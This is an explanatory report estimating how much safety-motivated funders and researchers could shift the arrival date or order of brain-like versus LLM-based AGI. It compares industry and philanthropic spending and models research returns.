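# How much safety-motivated funders and researchers can change whether brain-like or LLM-based AGI comes first

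## What are the two routes to AGI, and who wants to change which comes first?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can. Researchers disagree about how it will arrive. Most AI companies hope to reach it with large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by making them larger, training them further and connecting them to tools. A much smaller group expects AGI to come from learning algorithms that work like the human brain's.

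Some funders, researchers and organisations work mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and some of them want to influence which kind of AGI arrives first. They can pay for research, choose what to work on, and decide what to publish. Industry spends far more on LLMs than any of them could spend on either route, so it is far from obvious that their choices change much.

### How LLMs learn

An LLM begins as a network with random settings. In pretraining, developers adjust it on an enormous amount of human writing until it predicts well what comes next. At this point it does little besides continue text. If asked for the largest island in Indonesia, for example, it may respond with more trivia questions, as a quiz sheet would (Byrnes, 2025, *Foom & Doom 2*). Two further stages turn it into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers and training shifts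 the model towards the ones they liked. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics or coding, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, thinks pretraining supplies nearly all of an LLM's ability. In his example, which uses partly invented numbers, a network with random settings produces a correct proof of some hard theorem with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises that to 0.1 per cent, human feedback to 1 per cent, and training on checkable problems to 30 per cent. Pretraining accounts for about 156 doublings of the probability and the later steps for about 8, although the last step looks the largest to a user. On this view, an LLM solves a problem mainly because a person would have written something similar in the same place. He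 adds that this could stop being true if the final stage of training grows large enough.

### How brain-like AGI would differ

Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a future AI that could do what people and whole societies do, such as inventing a science from nothing, using the same algorithmic tricks as the brain. It would still be machine learning, but it would be less like an LLM than like MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that learned games by planning and by trial and error.

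Such a system would start with no learned knowledge. It would act, predict what follows, and build a model of its surroundings by correcting its wrong predictions. Its programmers would write a reward function, which is code that scores what happens, much as pain and the taste of food do for an animal. The system would learn from those scores which plans are worth pursuing, and it would keep learning for as long as it ran.

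The two designs differ most in how they treat other people's behaviour. Pretraining an LLM on a sentence makes it more likely to write that sentence in the same context. A brain-like system that heard the sentence would learn something about the speaker, and would repeat the words only if doing so served one of its goals. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes compares the brain-like route to AlphaZero, which had to reach human level at board games from scratch. He also points to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without a grammatical language to copy. An LLM trained on data with no grammatical language would not produce any.

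Some researchers reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes lists several, including the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think evolution equips the cortex with specialised structure. If they are right, anyone trying to build brain-like AGI would have to work out that structure as well as the learning rule, which sounds like more work.

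Byrnes also sets a higher bar for AGI than the definition above. His test case is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. He does not expect LLMs ever to do this, and he loosely guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away. Part of his argument in 2025 was that imitation is naturally limited to existing human knowledge. In a June 2026 note on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he regretted using the word "plateau". His revised claim, which is harder to refute, is that LLMs may keep improving at some things, as chess engines do, while remaining bad at others that matter more.

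### Emulations, chips and hybrids

Brain-like AGI is different from a copy of a particular person's brain. Daniel Eth's *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) distinguishes three pathways to AGI. In "de novo" AGI, programmers devise the algorithms themselves; LLMs belong in this category. In "neuromorphic" AGI, they study the brain and borrow key features of its design, which is close to what Byrnes means by brain-like. In whole brain emulation, they scan a particular person's brain, turn the scan into a model and run it on a computer, and the result behaves much as that person would.

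According to Eth, neuromorphic AGI requires more conceptual understanding of how the brain computes than emulation does, while emulation requires more detailed knowledge of the brain, probably more computing power, and almost certainly nanoscale probes that can record what happens inside living synapses. Researchers could therefore understand the brain well enough to imitate its methods long before they could copy a brain. A partial brain emulation, a working model of some part or aspect of the brain, could help researchers build either.

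Engineers also use "neuromorphic" for chips whose circuits imitate neurons. A brain-like learning algorithm would not need these chips. Byrnes expects such an algorithm to run on something like a single gaming graphics card.

The line between the two routes is also blurry. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2* that developers can move gradually from LLMs to something like MuZero, and that if MuZero-style systems do take over, they will probably contain LLMs as components. Byrnes thinks the two differ wildly in safety. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) helps make the disagreement more precise. It arranges AI methods as a family tree, from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning (2010) and the transformer (2017) to chatbots (2022) and models that reason step by step (2024), and asks how far back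 AGI's last common ancestor with today's LLMs will be. Brain-like AGI in Byrnes's sense would have to branch off before the transformer, because it doesn't imitate text at all. A system that added lifelong learning to a pretrained LLM would branch off much later, and most people would call it LLM-based. Asking which route "won" makes less sense the more likely such mixtures are.

### The idea of steering technology

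Trying to change the order in which technologies arrive is called differential technology development, an idea that can be traced fairly clearly to Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom assumed that nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but argued that people can affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps their sequence. He concluded that they should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. His main example was nanotechnology, where he wanted defences in place before many powers had offensive capabilities. He also noted that nanotechnology would make it much easier to upload human minds, so getting it early might be worthwhile for anyone who thought it important to reach superintelligence through uploading rather than AI.

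Bostrom noted in a parenthesis, which later discussions tend to pass over, that how much power we have here "depends on how we define 'we'". A government that controls the chip supply is in a very different position from a foundation that funds neuroscientists.

Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that people can sort technologies into dangerous and protective ones as easily as the definition suggests. A missile shield looks defensive, yet many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed shield would make an American first strike more likely. A better example is Bostrom's own 2002 list, which included superintelligence among the technologies to hurry along because it would help with other risks. Nielsen suspects that few people today would agree. He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. Public opposition never stopped nuclear power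 as a whole, but it plausibly raised costs so much that some kinds of reactor were never built. Commercial potential therefore depends partly on what people do about a technology, which leaves more room for influence than Bostrom's premise implies, though Nielsen's example is a mass movement and not a small group of funders.

### Why they push in different directions

People who worry about AI risk disagree about which route they want first. Those who favour LLMs point out that these models do much of their reasoning in readable text, that developers can test them now, and that they start from human behaviour. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, whereas some other algorithms might. Byrnes is unpersuaded because he thinks an LLM that reached AGI would do so by relying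 less on imitation and more on reinforcement learning, and so would lose the features that make today's models fairly safe. Eth hopes for whole brain emulation first, because an emulation would inherit human values such as compassion, and fast-thinking emulations of careful people might then build other kinds of AGI more safely. But he supports the work only if it does not make neuromorphic AGI more likely to come first, and Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, expected that it would. Byrnes would like AGI of any kind to be delayed so that safety research can catch up, although he doubts that campaigns aimed at LLMs achieve this. The Future of Life Institute (2025), on its podcast page for *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, announces a public statement against unsafe superintelligence, which would apply to either route.

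### Date, gap and order

These aims call for different effects, which discussions of steering often conflate. An action can change the date when one kind of AGI arrives, the order in which the two kinds arrive, or the arrival gap, which is the date of brain-like AGI minus the date of LLM-based AGI (negative if brain-like AGI comes first). Someone who wants more time for safety research before any AGI exists cares about the earlier of the two dates. Someone who hopes to use LLM-based AGI to prepare for brain-like AGI cares about the gap. The order matters most to someone who thinks the first AGI will determine what happens afterwards.

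Suppose, purely for illustration, that LLM-based AGI would arrive in 2032 and brain-like AGI in 2044.

| Action | LLM-based AGI | Brain-like AGI | Arrival gap | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2032 | 2044 | 12 years | LLM-based |
| Speed up brain-like AGI by 5 years | 2032 | 2039 | 7 years | LLM-based |
| Delay both by 3 years | 2035 | 2047 | 12 years | LLM-based |
| Delay LLM-based AGI by 3 years and speed up brain-like AGI by 5 | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years | LLM-based |

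Shifting one route's arrival at AGI by five years would be an extraordinary achievement for a small funder, but it wouldn't change which route comes first if the gap between them were longer than that. If the gap were two years, the same shift would reverse the order.

Nobody knows when either kind of AGI will arrive, so in practice an action changes the probability that one comes before the other. Bringing brain-like AGI forward by one year reverses the order only if it would otherwise have arrived less than a year after LLM-based AGI. If the chance of that is 3 per cent, the year of acceleration raises the probability that brain-like AGI comes first by 3 percentage points. People who expect a long gap in either direction should therefore expect to have little influence over the order, even if they think they can change the dates considerably.

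The dates may also depend on each other. Byrnes expects that if LLMs become AGI, they will invent the more powerful brain-like kind. In that case, hastening LLM-based AGI would hasten brain-like AGI too, and the gap between the two dates might barely change. If LLMs never become AGI, which he thinks more likely, there is no gap to change. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes judges that a pause in training ever-larger models is probably good if LLMs are the path to transformative AI, but probably counterproductive if the path lies well outside today's methods.

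There are three main positions on how much safety-motivated funders and researchers can influence when AGI arrives and which route comes first. One is that their influence is negligible, because industry spending and other people's research would produce each kind of AGI at nearly the same time without them. Another is that their efforts backfire by speeding up the wrong route or AGI as a whole. The third is that they can shift a date or a probability slightly, but enough to justify the effort, for example by working in a small field, contributing a scarce skill or timing a decision about publication well.

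## How much money and how many people stand behind each route?

The argument that safety-motivated actors have negligible influence starts with the difference in budgets. Four technology companies will spend about $730 billion in 2026 on buildings and equipment, most of it for AI. Astera Institute and Flourish, two organisations trying to build AI on principles from the brain, have about $2.1 billion between them, and Astera's share has to last ten years.

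These sums aren't directly comparable. The first pays for data centres that are also used for much besides AI research, while the second pays mainly for research. How large a $10 million grant looks therefore depends on what you compare it with.

### Data centres and chips

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the full-year capital spending forecasts that the four companies gave investors in October 2026. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, a total of $720–740 billion. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Spending looks set to grow further in 2027, when Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

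Only part of the whole amount is AI spending, though newspapers often treat all of it that way, as The Business Times does in the title *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter, and cloud divisions rent machines to customers who run ordinary software as well as AI. Even the machines that run LLMs spend much of their time answering users' questions, which brings AGI closer only by earning money.

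The chips in a data centre could also train a brain-like system if someone found an algorithm worth training, so part of this spending would help whichever route needed the computing power. It might not help brain-like AGI much if Byrnes is right that a single gaming graphics card could run such a system.

The AI labs rent much of what these companies build, so adding the labs' computing bills to the four companies' capital spending would count many of the same machines twice. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has promised Google's cloud division about $121 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It has also signed very large contracts with Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic's commitments of this kind came to $900.9 billion by 10 November 2026 (Observer, 2026, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*).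 Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest stretches to 2045.

### Research at the LLM labs

A research grant is better compared with the labs' own research spending. Anthropic's spending is unusually well documented because the company had to publish detailed accounts in October 2026 before offering shares to the public.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and free access to Claude cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude, about five times as much as in the first half of 2025.

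Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Sacra. Some of the increase probably had little to do with research. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which it uses when customers need more than its long-term contracts can supply.

Anthropic also spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Technical employees make up 56 per cent of its staff, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. If they cost the same as everyone else, research computing and technical staff together came to about $7.7 billion in six months, or roughly $15 billion a year. This estimate is inflated by including many engineers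 who work on products, but it also leaves out the growth in spending since June and the higher pay that technical staff probably receive.

AI research and development costs very roughly $100–200 billion a year worldwide. Anthropic's $15 billion would be about a tenth of that, which seems plausible. But with one lab's research computing growing fivefold in a year, any worldwide estimate soon becomes too low.

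Staff numbers have grown more slowly than budgets. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Probably around 3,000 of the 5,300 are technical staff. But headcount is becoming a poor measure of effort. By August 2026, people in Anthropic's research organisations were directing AI agents that worked 19 hours for every human hour, Financial Express reports. An agent's hour may be worth much less than a researcher's, and small laboratories can rent agents too, though they can afford far fewer.

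### Astera and Flourish

Jed McCaleb, who made a fortune in cryptocurrency, founded Astera in 2020 with the biologist Seemay Chou. It now runs two linked programmes, one in neuroscience and one in AI.

Astera (2025) announced more than $600 million over ten years for neuroscience under Doris Tsao, who is known for working out how the brain represents faces and objects. Tsao's hypothesis is that the brain builds its picture of the world from elementary units and rules for combining them, much as a language builds sentences from words. Her team plans to record large numbers of neurons during many kinds of experience and behaviour, then stimulate neurons in patterns that the hypothesis predicts will create or change a perception. If the predicted perceptions appear, that will be good evidence that the team understands how the brain encodes what it perceives.

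Two months later, in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) promised more than $1 billion for AGI research over the next decade. George came from Google DeepMind. Before that, he co-founded Vicarious, whose software learned to break text CAPTCHAs from few examples, and worked at Numenta on a theory of how the neocortex learns. The two commitments are separate, so Astera has promised at least $1.6 billion, or an average of $160 million a year.

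The AGI programme fits the meaning of "brain-like" used here fairly well. According to Astera's *Neuro-AI*, its researchers want to know how an agent keeps learning from experience, how it works out which actions earned a delayed reward, and how planning arises. They look to the neocortex for algorithms and reject the view that scale is enough. But Astera calls the work exploratory and has not committed to the design Byrnes describes.

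George hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026, according to QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a repost of a Forbes profile. Split evenly among them, the $1 billion would provide over $3 million a year per researcher, including computing. Money is therefore unlikely to be the lab's main constraint at first, but recruiting may be, because the lab competes with companies that pay extraordinarily well. Anthropic's personnel expenses come to about $1.2 million a year per employee. That understates the average, because it divides the expenses by the September headcount, and Anthropic had fewer employees when it incurred them. Astera hopes to attract people who care about the mission and want to publish their work.

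Flourish is a start-up with $500 million in funding, a reported valuation of $2.5 billion and the backing of Jeff Bezos. According to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, which summarises a June 2026 Wired article, Flourish plans to have neuroscientists and AI researchers work together to find the brain's core algorithm, then use it to build systems that learn continuously on a tiny fraction of the power LLMs need. Its aim, at least, is brain-like. The $500 million is a total, so if Flourish spent it over five years, which is only an assumption, it would add $100 million a year.

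Astera and Flourish together would then spend about $260 million a year. This is a minimum for the brain-like route because it leaves out universities and related work inside the largest AI companies. George, for example, worked on agents with memory and planning at Google DeepMind, where his salary would have counted as ordinary AI research.

### Neuroscience and brain emulation

Estimates of worldwide spending on basic neuroscience vary by a factor of eight, depending on what they include. The State of Brain Emulation 2025 report puts it at about $0.5 billion a year. Broader counts reach $2–4 billion. They include research on brain circuits, computer models of those circuits, connectomics (mapping which neurons connect to which) and the biophysics of single cells. Spending on all neuroscience is around $30 billion, but most of that goes to research on diseases.

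According to the same report, fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation. Funding for whole brain emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Ten million dollars would be a large addition to that field, but it would add less to brain-like AGI research, because much emulation work is scanning and reconstructing tissue, and a map of a brain doesn't by itself reveal how the brain learns. Only a fraction of basic neuroscience concerns learning algorithms, so the $0.5–4 billion figure is the right comparison for a funder who wants to add to general knowledge of the brain, but it is misleading for one who wants to support AGI research directly.

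### Other companies looking for a successor to LLMs

Several new companies also doubt that today's methods will be enough, and they have raised more than Flourish. Few of them are clearly brain-like.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs to continue his work on world models, which are a system's internal representations of its surroundings. AMI raised $1 billion in its first funding round, according to QOSHE. Its work only partly matches the brain-like route, because Byrnes describes a learned world model as one component of a brain-like system, but engineers can build a world model without imitating how the brain learns. If AMI's researchers solved planning with world models, anyone building a brain-like system could use the result.

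Ineffable Intelligence, the company of David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, relies on reinforcement learning from experience. That puts it close to Byrnes's definition of brain-like AGI, which depends on how a system learns. A definition that required the work to be based on neuroscience would exclude the company.

The same Forbes profile names Safe Superintelligence, which the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever set up, and Bezos's Project Prometheus as research ventures with billions in funding and no clear commercial plan. This doesn't show that either company is working on brain-like AGI, so neither belongs in the brain-like total without evidence about its learning algorithms.

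These companies matter to a small funder in any case. They show that investors will fund alternatives to LLMs on a scale that philanthropists rarely match, so researchers with promising ideas outside the mainstream can seek money from investors. The companies also compete for the same small group of researchers.

### Does Astera count as safety-motivated?

Astera, a philanthropic organisation, wants AGI to come from a different direction and mentions safety in its announcements. If it counts as a safety-motivated actor, such actors already supply more than half of the $260 million.

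In his announcement, McCaleb gives two reasons for the programme. He says current systems lack abilities such as long-range planning and learning from a few examples, and that their "safety and alignment challenges" remain unsolved, since nobody can reliably keep a model's goals in line with human values or explain its decisions. He also told Forbes that AI that works more like a human brain would be easier to understand than something mathematical and "very alien".

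Other statements give safety less emphasis. Astera's standing description of its AI work presents efficiency and human-like learning as the goals and doesn't mention safety. Tsao's programme aims to explain conscious experience, make better treatments possible, such as a visual prosthesis for blind people, and inspire new kinds of AI. McCaleb writes that the purpose of the AGI effort is to "accelerate" safe and aligned AGI, and that distributed work across the field will serve progress better than secrecy. Someone mainly concerned about the danger would at least discuss whether acceleration and openness might increase it.

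On this evidence, Astera does not meet the definition used here, because reducing risk does not appear to be its main reason for acting. It is better described as a funder that wants brain-like AGI for several reasons and expects it to be safer. Mission statements are weak evidence anyway. Observer notes that Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and Anthropic is one of the world's largest spenders on LLMs.

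Astera's money is therefore part of the baseline against which a safety-motivated grant's effect should be measured. A single donor can change that baseline substantially. McCaleb created one of the largest programmes on this route by himself, though his fortune, about $3.9 billion by Forbes's estimate, is modest beside those of the technology companies' founders.

### How much safety money is there?

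AI safety philanthropy has no official yearly total. Charities, individual donors and companies all contribute, and they define "safety" differently. Some count only technical research, while others include policy, campaigning and training for new researchers.

Anthropic's share sale could soon greatly increase the money available. The company recorded a $2.0 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 for matching its employees' donations. Both Rijo and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, describe the charge as non-cash. Anthropic's seven founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 per cent of their shares eventually, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A public benefit subsidiary of the company holds another 847 million shares, which would be worth about $63 billion at $74 each, the middle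 of the price range in November.

None of this money is set aside for AI safety. Much of it may go to other causes, the pledges have no deadline, and their value depends on the share price. But if even a small part went to AI safety, donors could sustain $1 billion a year. These donors would owe their wealth to the success of LLMs, which may affect how eager they are to fund a rival approach.

### What share would a grant be?

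The table compares $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, each spent in one year, with existing yearly spending. It assumes Astera spends its commitments evenly over ten years and Flourish its funding over five.

| Compared with | Yearly spending | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLM route** | | | | |
| Capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 0.0014% | 0.014% | 0.14% |
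| Worldwide AI research and development | $100–200 billion | 0.005–0.01% | 0.05–0.1% | 0.5–1% |
| Anthropic's research computing and technical staff | about $15 billion | 0.07% | 0.7% | 7% |
| **Brain-like route** | | | | |
| Astera and Flourish | about $260 million | 4% | 38% | 385% |
| Basic neuroscience | $0.5–4 billion | 0.25–2% | 2.5–20% | 25–200% |

The 38 per cent is the least certain of these figures, because it is calculated as if two organisations made up the whole brain-like route. If 1 per cent of worldwide AI research spending already goes into methods that a brain-like AGI would need, such as continual learning and planning, the route would have another $1–2 billion a year, and $100 million's share of its funding would fall to between 4 and 8 per cent. That would still be at least forty times as large as $100 million's share of worldwide AI research spending.

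## How does a grant or a researcher translate into a change of date?

A grant's share of a route's funding does not tell a funder how many days the money would save. That also depends on how long the route still has to run and on how much faster research goes when more effort goes into it. A simple formula combines the three:

shift in arrival date = T × [1 − (1 + x)^(−λ)]

T is the number of years the route would take without the actor. x is the actor's extra effort each year as a share of everyone else's, so x = 0.01 means the actor adds 1 per cent. The parameter λ (lambda) measures how strongly the speed of research responds to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed, but if λ is 0.5, it raises the speed by only 41 per cent.

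The formula follows from assuming that the speed of progress is proportional to effort raised to the power λ. Multiplying effort by 1 + x then multiplies speed by (1 + x)^λ, so the remaining work takes T × (1 + x)^(−λ) years instead of T. The shift in the date is the difference between these two times, which is close to T × λ × x when x is small.

### A worked example

Suppose AGI is ten years away on either route, and a funder adds the same sum every year until it arrives. Relevant neuroscience costs $1.5 billion a year and AI research costs $150 billion, each the middle of a very rough range.

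| Route and existing yearly spending | Added each year | Share (x) | Shift if λ = 1 | Shift if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like, $1.5 billion | $10 million | 0.67% | 24 days | 12 days |
| Brain-like, $1.5 billion | $100 million | 6.7% | 7.5 months | 4 months |
| LLM-based, $150 billion | $10 million | 0.0067% | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| LLM-based, $150 billion | $100 million | 0.067% | 2.4 days | 1.2 days |

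These illustrations depend heavily on the spending figures. At λ = 1, $10 million a year brings brain-like AGI forward by 72 days if spending on relevant neuroscience is $0.5 billion a year, but by 9 days if it is $4 billion. If Astera and Flourish, with about $260 million a year, are the only serious effort on the brain-like route, the shift is more than four months.

The choice of ten years has little effect on the shift per dollar. A route that needs twenty years gives the funder twice the shift, but at twice the total cost. At λ = 1, a small funder gets a shift of about 24 days for each $100 million in either case.

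Growth in the field matters more. The table assumes that everyone else's spending stays constant. If spending on the brain-like route quadruples over the decade while the grant stays at $10 million a year, the shift falls from 24 days to 6 at λ = 1, because by the end of the decade the field does the same work four times as fast. At λ = 0.5, the shift falls from 12 days to about 4, and early grants do more than later ones because a dollar adds twice as much progress when the field is a quarter of its eventual size.

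LLM research is growing much faster than that. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), computing power quadruples every year. At that rate, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a lab that starts a year late can follow an earlier lab's path, a year behind, using one eighth of its computing for research where the earlier lab used half. The same contribution would be a quarter as large, relative to the field, if made a year later.

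The formula also works for people. One more average researcher in a field of 500, the upper limit for brain emulation, adds 0.2 per cent to the field's work. Over ten years, that changes the date by about a week at λ = 1 and half that at λ = 0.5. Someone who does the work of ten average researchers adds 2 per cent, or about 70 days at λ = 1. The formula is based on effective work, so someone with a scarce skill can matter far more than an average researcher, though it is hard to know in advance who that will be.

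Researchers also need computing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats research effort as a combination of human work and computing, in which doubling both doubles the effort, but doubling only the people raises it by less. If salaries are half of a field's costs, 1 per cent more staff with no extra computing adds about 0.5 per cent to its effort. The shortfall would be smaller on the brain-like route if Byrnes is right that such a system needs little computing.

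### How much extra effort speeds up research

Estimates of λ come from the economics of ideas, which treats knowledge as something that researchers produce. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses an equation that Jones proposed in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of a technology, E is the research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as earlier ones accumulate.

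β has no place in the date formula. Later problems may be much harder than earlier ones, but they are equally hard with and without the grant. As long as everyone else's effort is steady, an actor who raises the speed of research by 1 per cent brings every later milestone forward by about 1 per cent of the time it would have taken.

λ is different because it concerns people working at the same time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls it the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. When λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

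Most estimates are well below 1. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from 0.10 to 0.85 from earlier studies, several of which used patent data from the United States and other rich countries. Only one of the listed ranges goes above 0.5. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. It also describes how much the estimates depend on the choice of data. Economists can measure effort in dollars or researchers, and results in patents or productivity, but none of these measures captures ideas very well.

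Recent models of AI progress use similar values. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, sets λ for software research at 0.4 by default. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* both use 0.5 for research computing. These values are modeling assumptions, so their agreement adds little to the older evidence.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each member of staff, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much mental work in total. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, which implies a λ between 0.10 and 0.44, similar to the estimates from the patent studies. They expected the time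 and computing needed for experiments to limit the speed-up. Five people's guesses about such an extreme scenario are weak evidence about a 1 per cent increase, and a real grant can buy computing as well as labour.

*GATE* cites work by Erdil and colleagues that puts the "returns" to software research at around 1.25. This is the ratio λ/β, which is larger than λ and easy to mistake for it. Returns of 1.25 mean that doubling research inputs eventually multiplies software efficiency by 2^1.25, or about 2.4. The ratio matters for whether self-improving AI would keep accelerating, but it does not mean that 1 per cent more funding makes research 1.25 per cent faster.

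For a small grant on the brain-like route, λ = 1 is therefore better treated as an upper bound and 0.5 as a reasonable guess, though most of the evidence is also consistent with a lower value. But a small field may duplicate less work than the national economies in the patent studies, because fewer people are trying the same thing.

### Logarithmic returns

People who compare philanthropic causes often use another rule, that benefits rise with the logarithm of the resources invested, so each doubling of the total brings the same benefit as the last. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that this holds in a field with many unrelated problems.

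The argument depends on the assumptions that the problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude and that hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones. For example, there might be as many problems that take 100 to 1,000 days of work as problems that take 10 to 100. Solving either group would then bring the same benefit, but the harder group would take ten times as much work.

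Cotton-Barratt tests how far the logarithmic rule depends on researchers choosing the right problems. In one example there are 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before. The rule predicts that further work is a fifth as productive after 1,000 units of effort as after 200. If researchers know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once, the figure is about a quarter. So the rule is roughly right even for a field that sets its priorities badly.

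An extra dollar's benefit is inversely proportional to what people have already invested, which explains why a small field attracts funders. This relationship describes problems getting harder as work accumulates, which β represents in Jones's equation, so it doesn't give a value for λ. If AGI requires a fixed total of work, $100 million brings it forward by however long the field would have taken to spend that much itself. At $1.5 billion a year, that is 24 days, the same as the λ = 1 result.

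Cotton-Barratt's rule excludes fields where one discovery is worth far more than all the others, and he warns that it can fail near the beginning or end of a field. Brain-like AGI could be an exception on both counts if it depends on a single missing learning algorithm, as Flourish hopes. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* suggests a Pareto distribution for such cases, in which a long history of failure is evidence that much work remains. In one simple version, a field that has spent $15 billion without success has an even chance of needing at least another $15 billion. The average shift from a grant is still 24 days if it funds the same search as everyone else. A grant for research that nobody else would try for years will most likely change nothing, but it could occasionally change the date by years.

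Other work has almost no diminishing returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away a heap of trash, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount removed. Scanning brain tissue is similar. Binder (2026), in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, calculates that scanning a human brain in one month instead of one year would take twelve times as many microscopes and robots, which amounts to λ = 1. But money cannot shorten the several weeks of chemical preparation, or the one to three months that neurons grown for experiments need to mature.

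### Binder's estimate for $100 million

Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, wrote the memo in April 2026 to assess whether whole brain emulation could reduce the risks of the transition to AGI. He thinks it probably could not, because emulations would come too late and cost too much to run. He also considers whether money for emulation might hasten AI by accident. An appendix that he produced with help from Anthropic's model Claude estimates the effect of $100 million by multiplying two numbers:

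3% (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × 7% ($100 million as a share of one year's relevant neuroscience) = 0.21%

That is 0.21 per cent of a year, or about 0.8 days. The appendix also gives a low estimate of 0.2 days and a high estimate of 4 days.

The table labels the result "per year of AI timeline", which would make it about 8 days if AGI were ten years away. But according to the text, the length of the timeline cancels out. A longer timeline includes more AI progress for neuroscience to contribute to, but it also makes $100 million a smaller share of all the neuroscience done by the end. The text is right if the funder spends $100 million once, which is the case Binder describes. The label would be right only if the funder spent $100 million every year.

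Both inputs are uncertain. The 3 per cent is an average over very different possibilities, and Binder thinks the single most likely value is zero. He also tries a model in which neuroscience has a 20 per cent chance per decade of producing a breakthrough that advances AI by five years. That averages one year per decade, or 10 per cent, which he considers generous. The 7 per cent is based on relevant neuroscience costing $1–2 billion a year, but another passage of the same appendix puts the cost of what appears to be the same research at $2–4 billion. At $3 billion, the estimate falls from 0.8 days to 0.4.

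More importantly for steering, the 3 per cent measures neuroscience's contribution to AI as a whole, and most AI research now concerns LLMs. An estimate for the brain-like route alone should use neuroscience's share of progress on that route, which must be much higher. If neuroscience supplied all of that progress, $100 million would move the date by 7 per cent of a year, or about 25 days instead of one, on the same evidence. The 25-day figure also matches the worked example, where $10 million a year for ten years moved the date by 24 days.

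The figure is probably somewhat lower. Brain-like AGI also needs people who can turn findings about the brain into working algorithms, and if neuroscience supplies only half of the progress, $100 million changes the date by about 12 days. Some of the money for emulation would also go to scans that reveal little about how brains learn. The calculation also assumes λ = 1, which makes no allowance for researchers duplicating one another's work.

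### From a change of date to a change of order

The chance that an earlier date for brain-like AGI also changes the order is approximately

change in probability = shift × probability density of the arrival gap at zero

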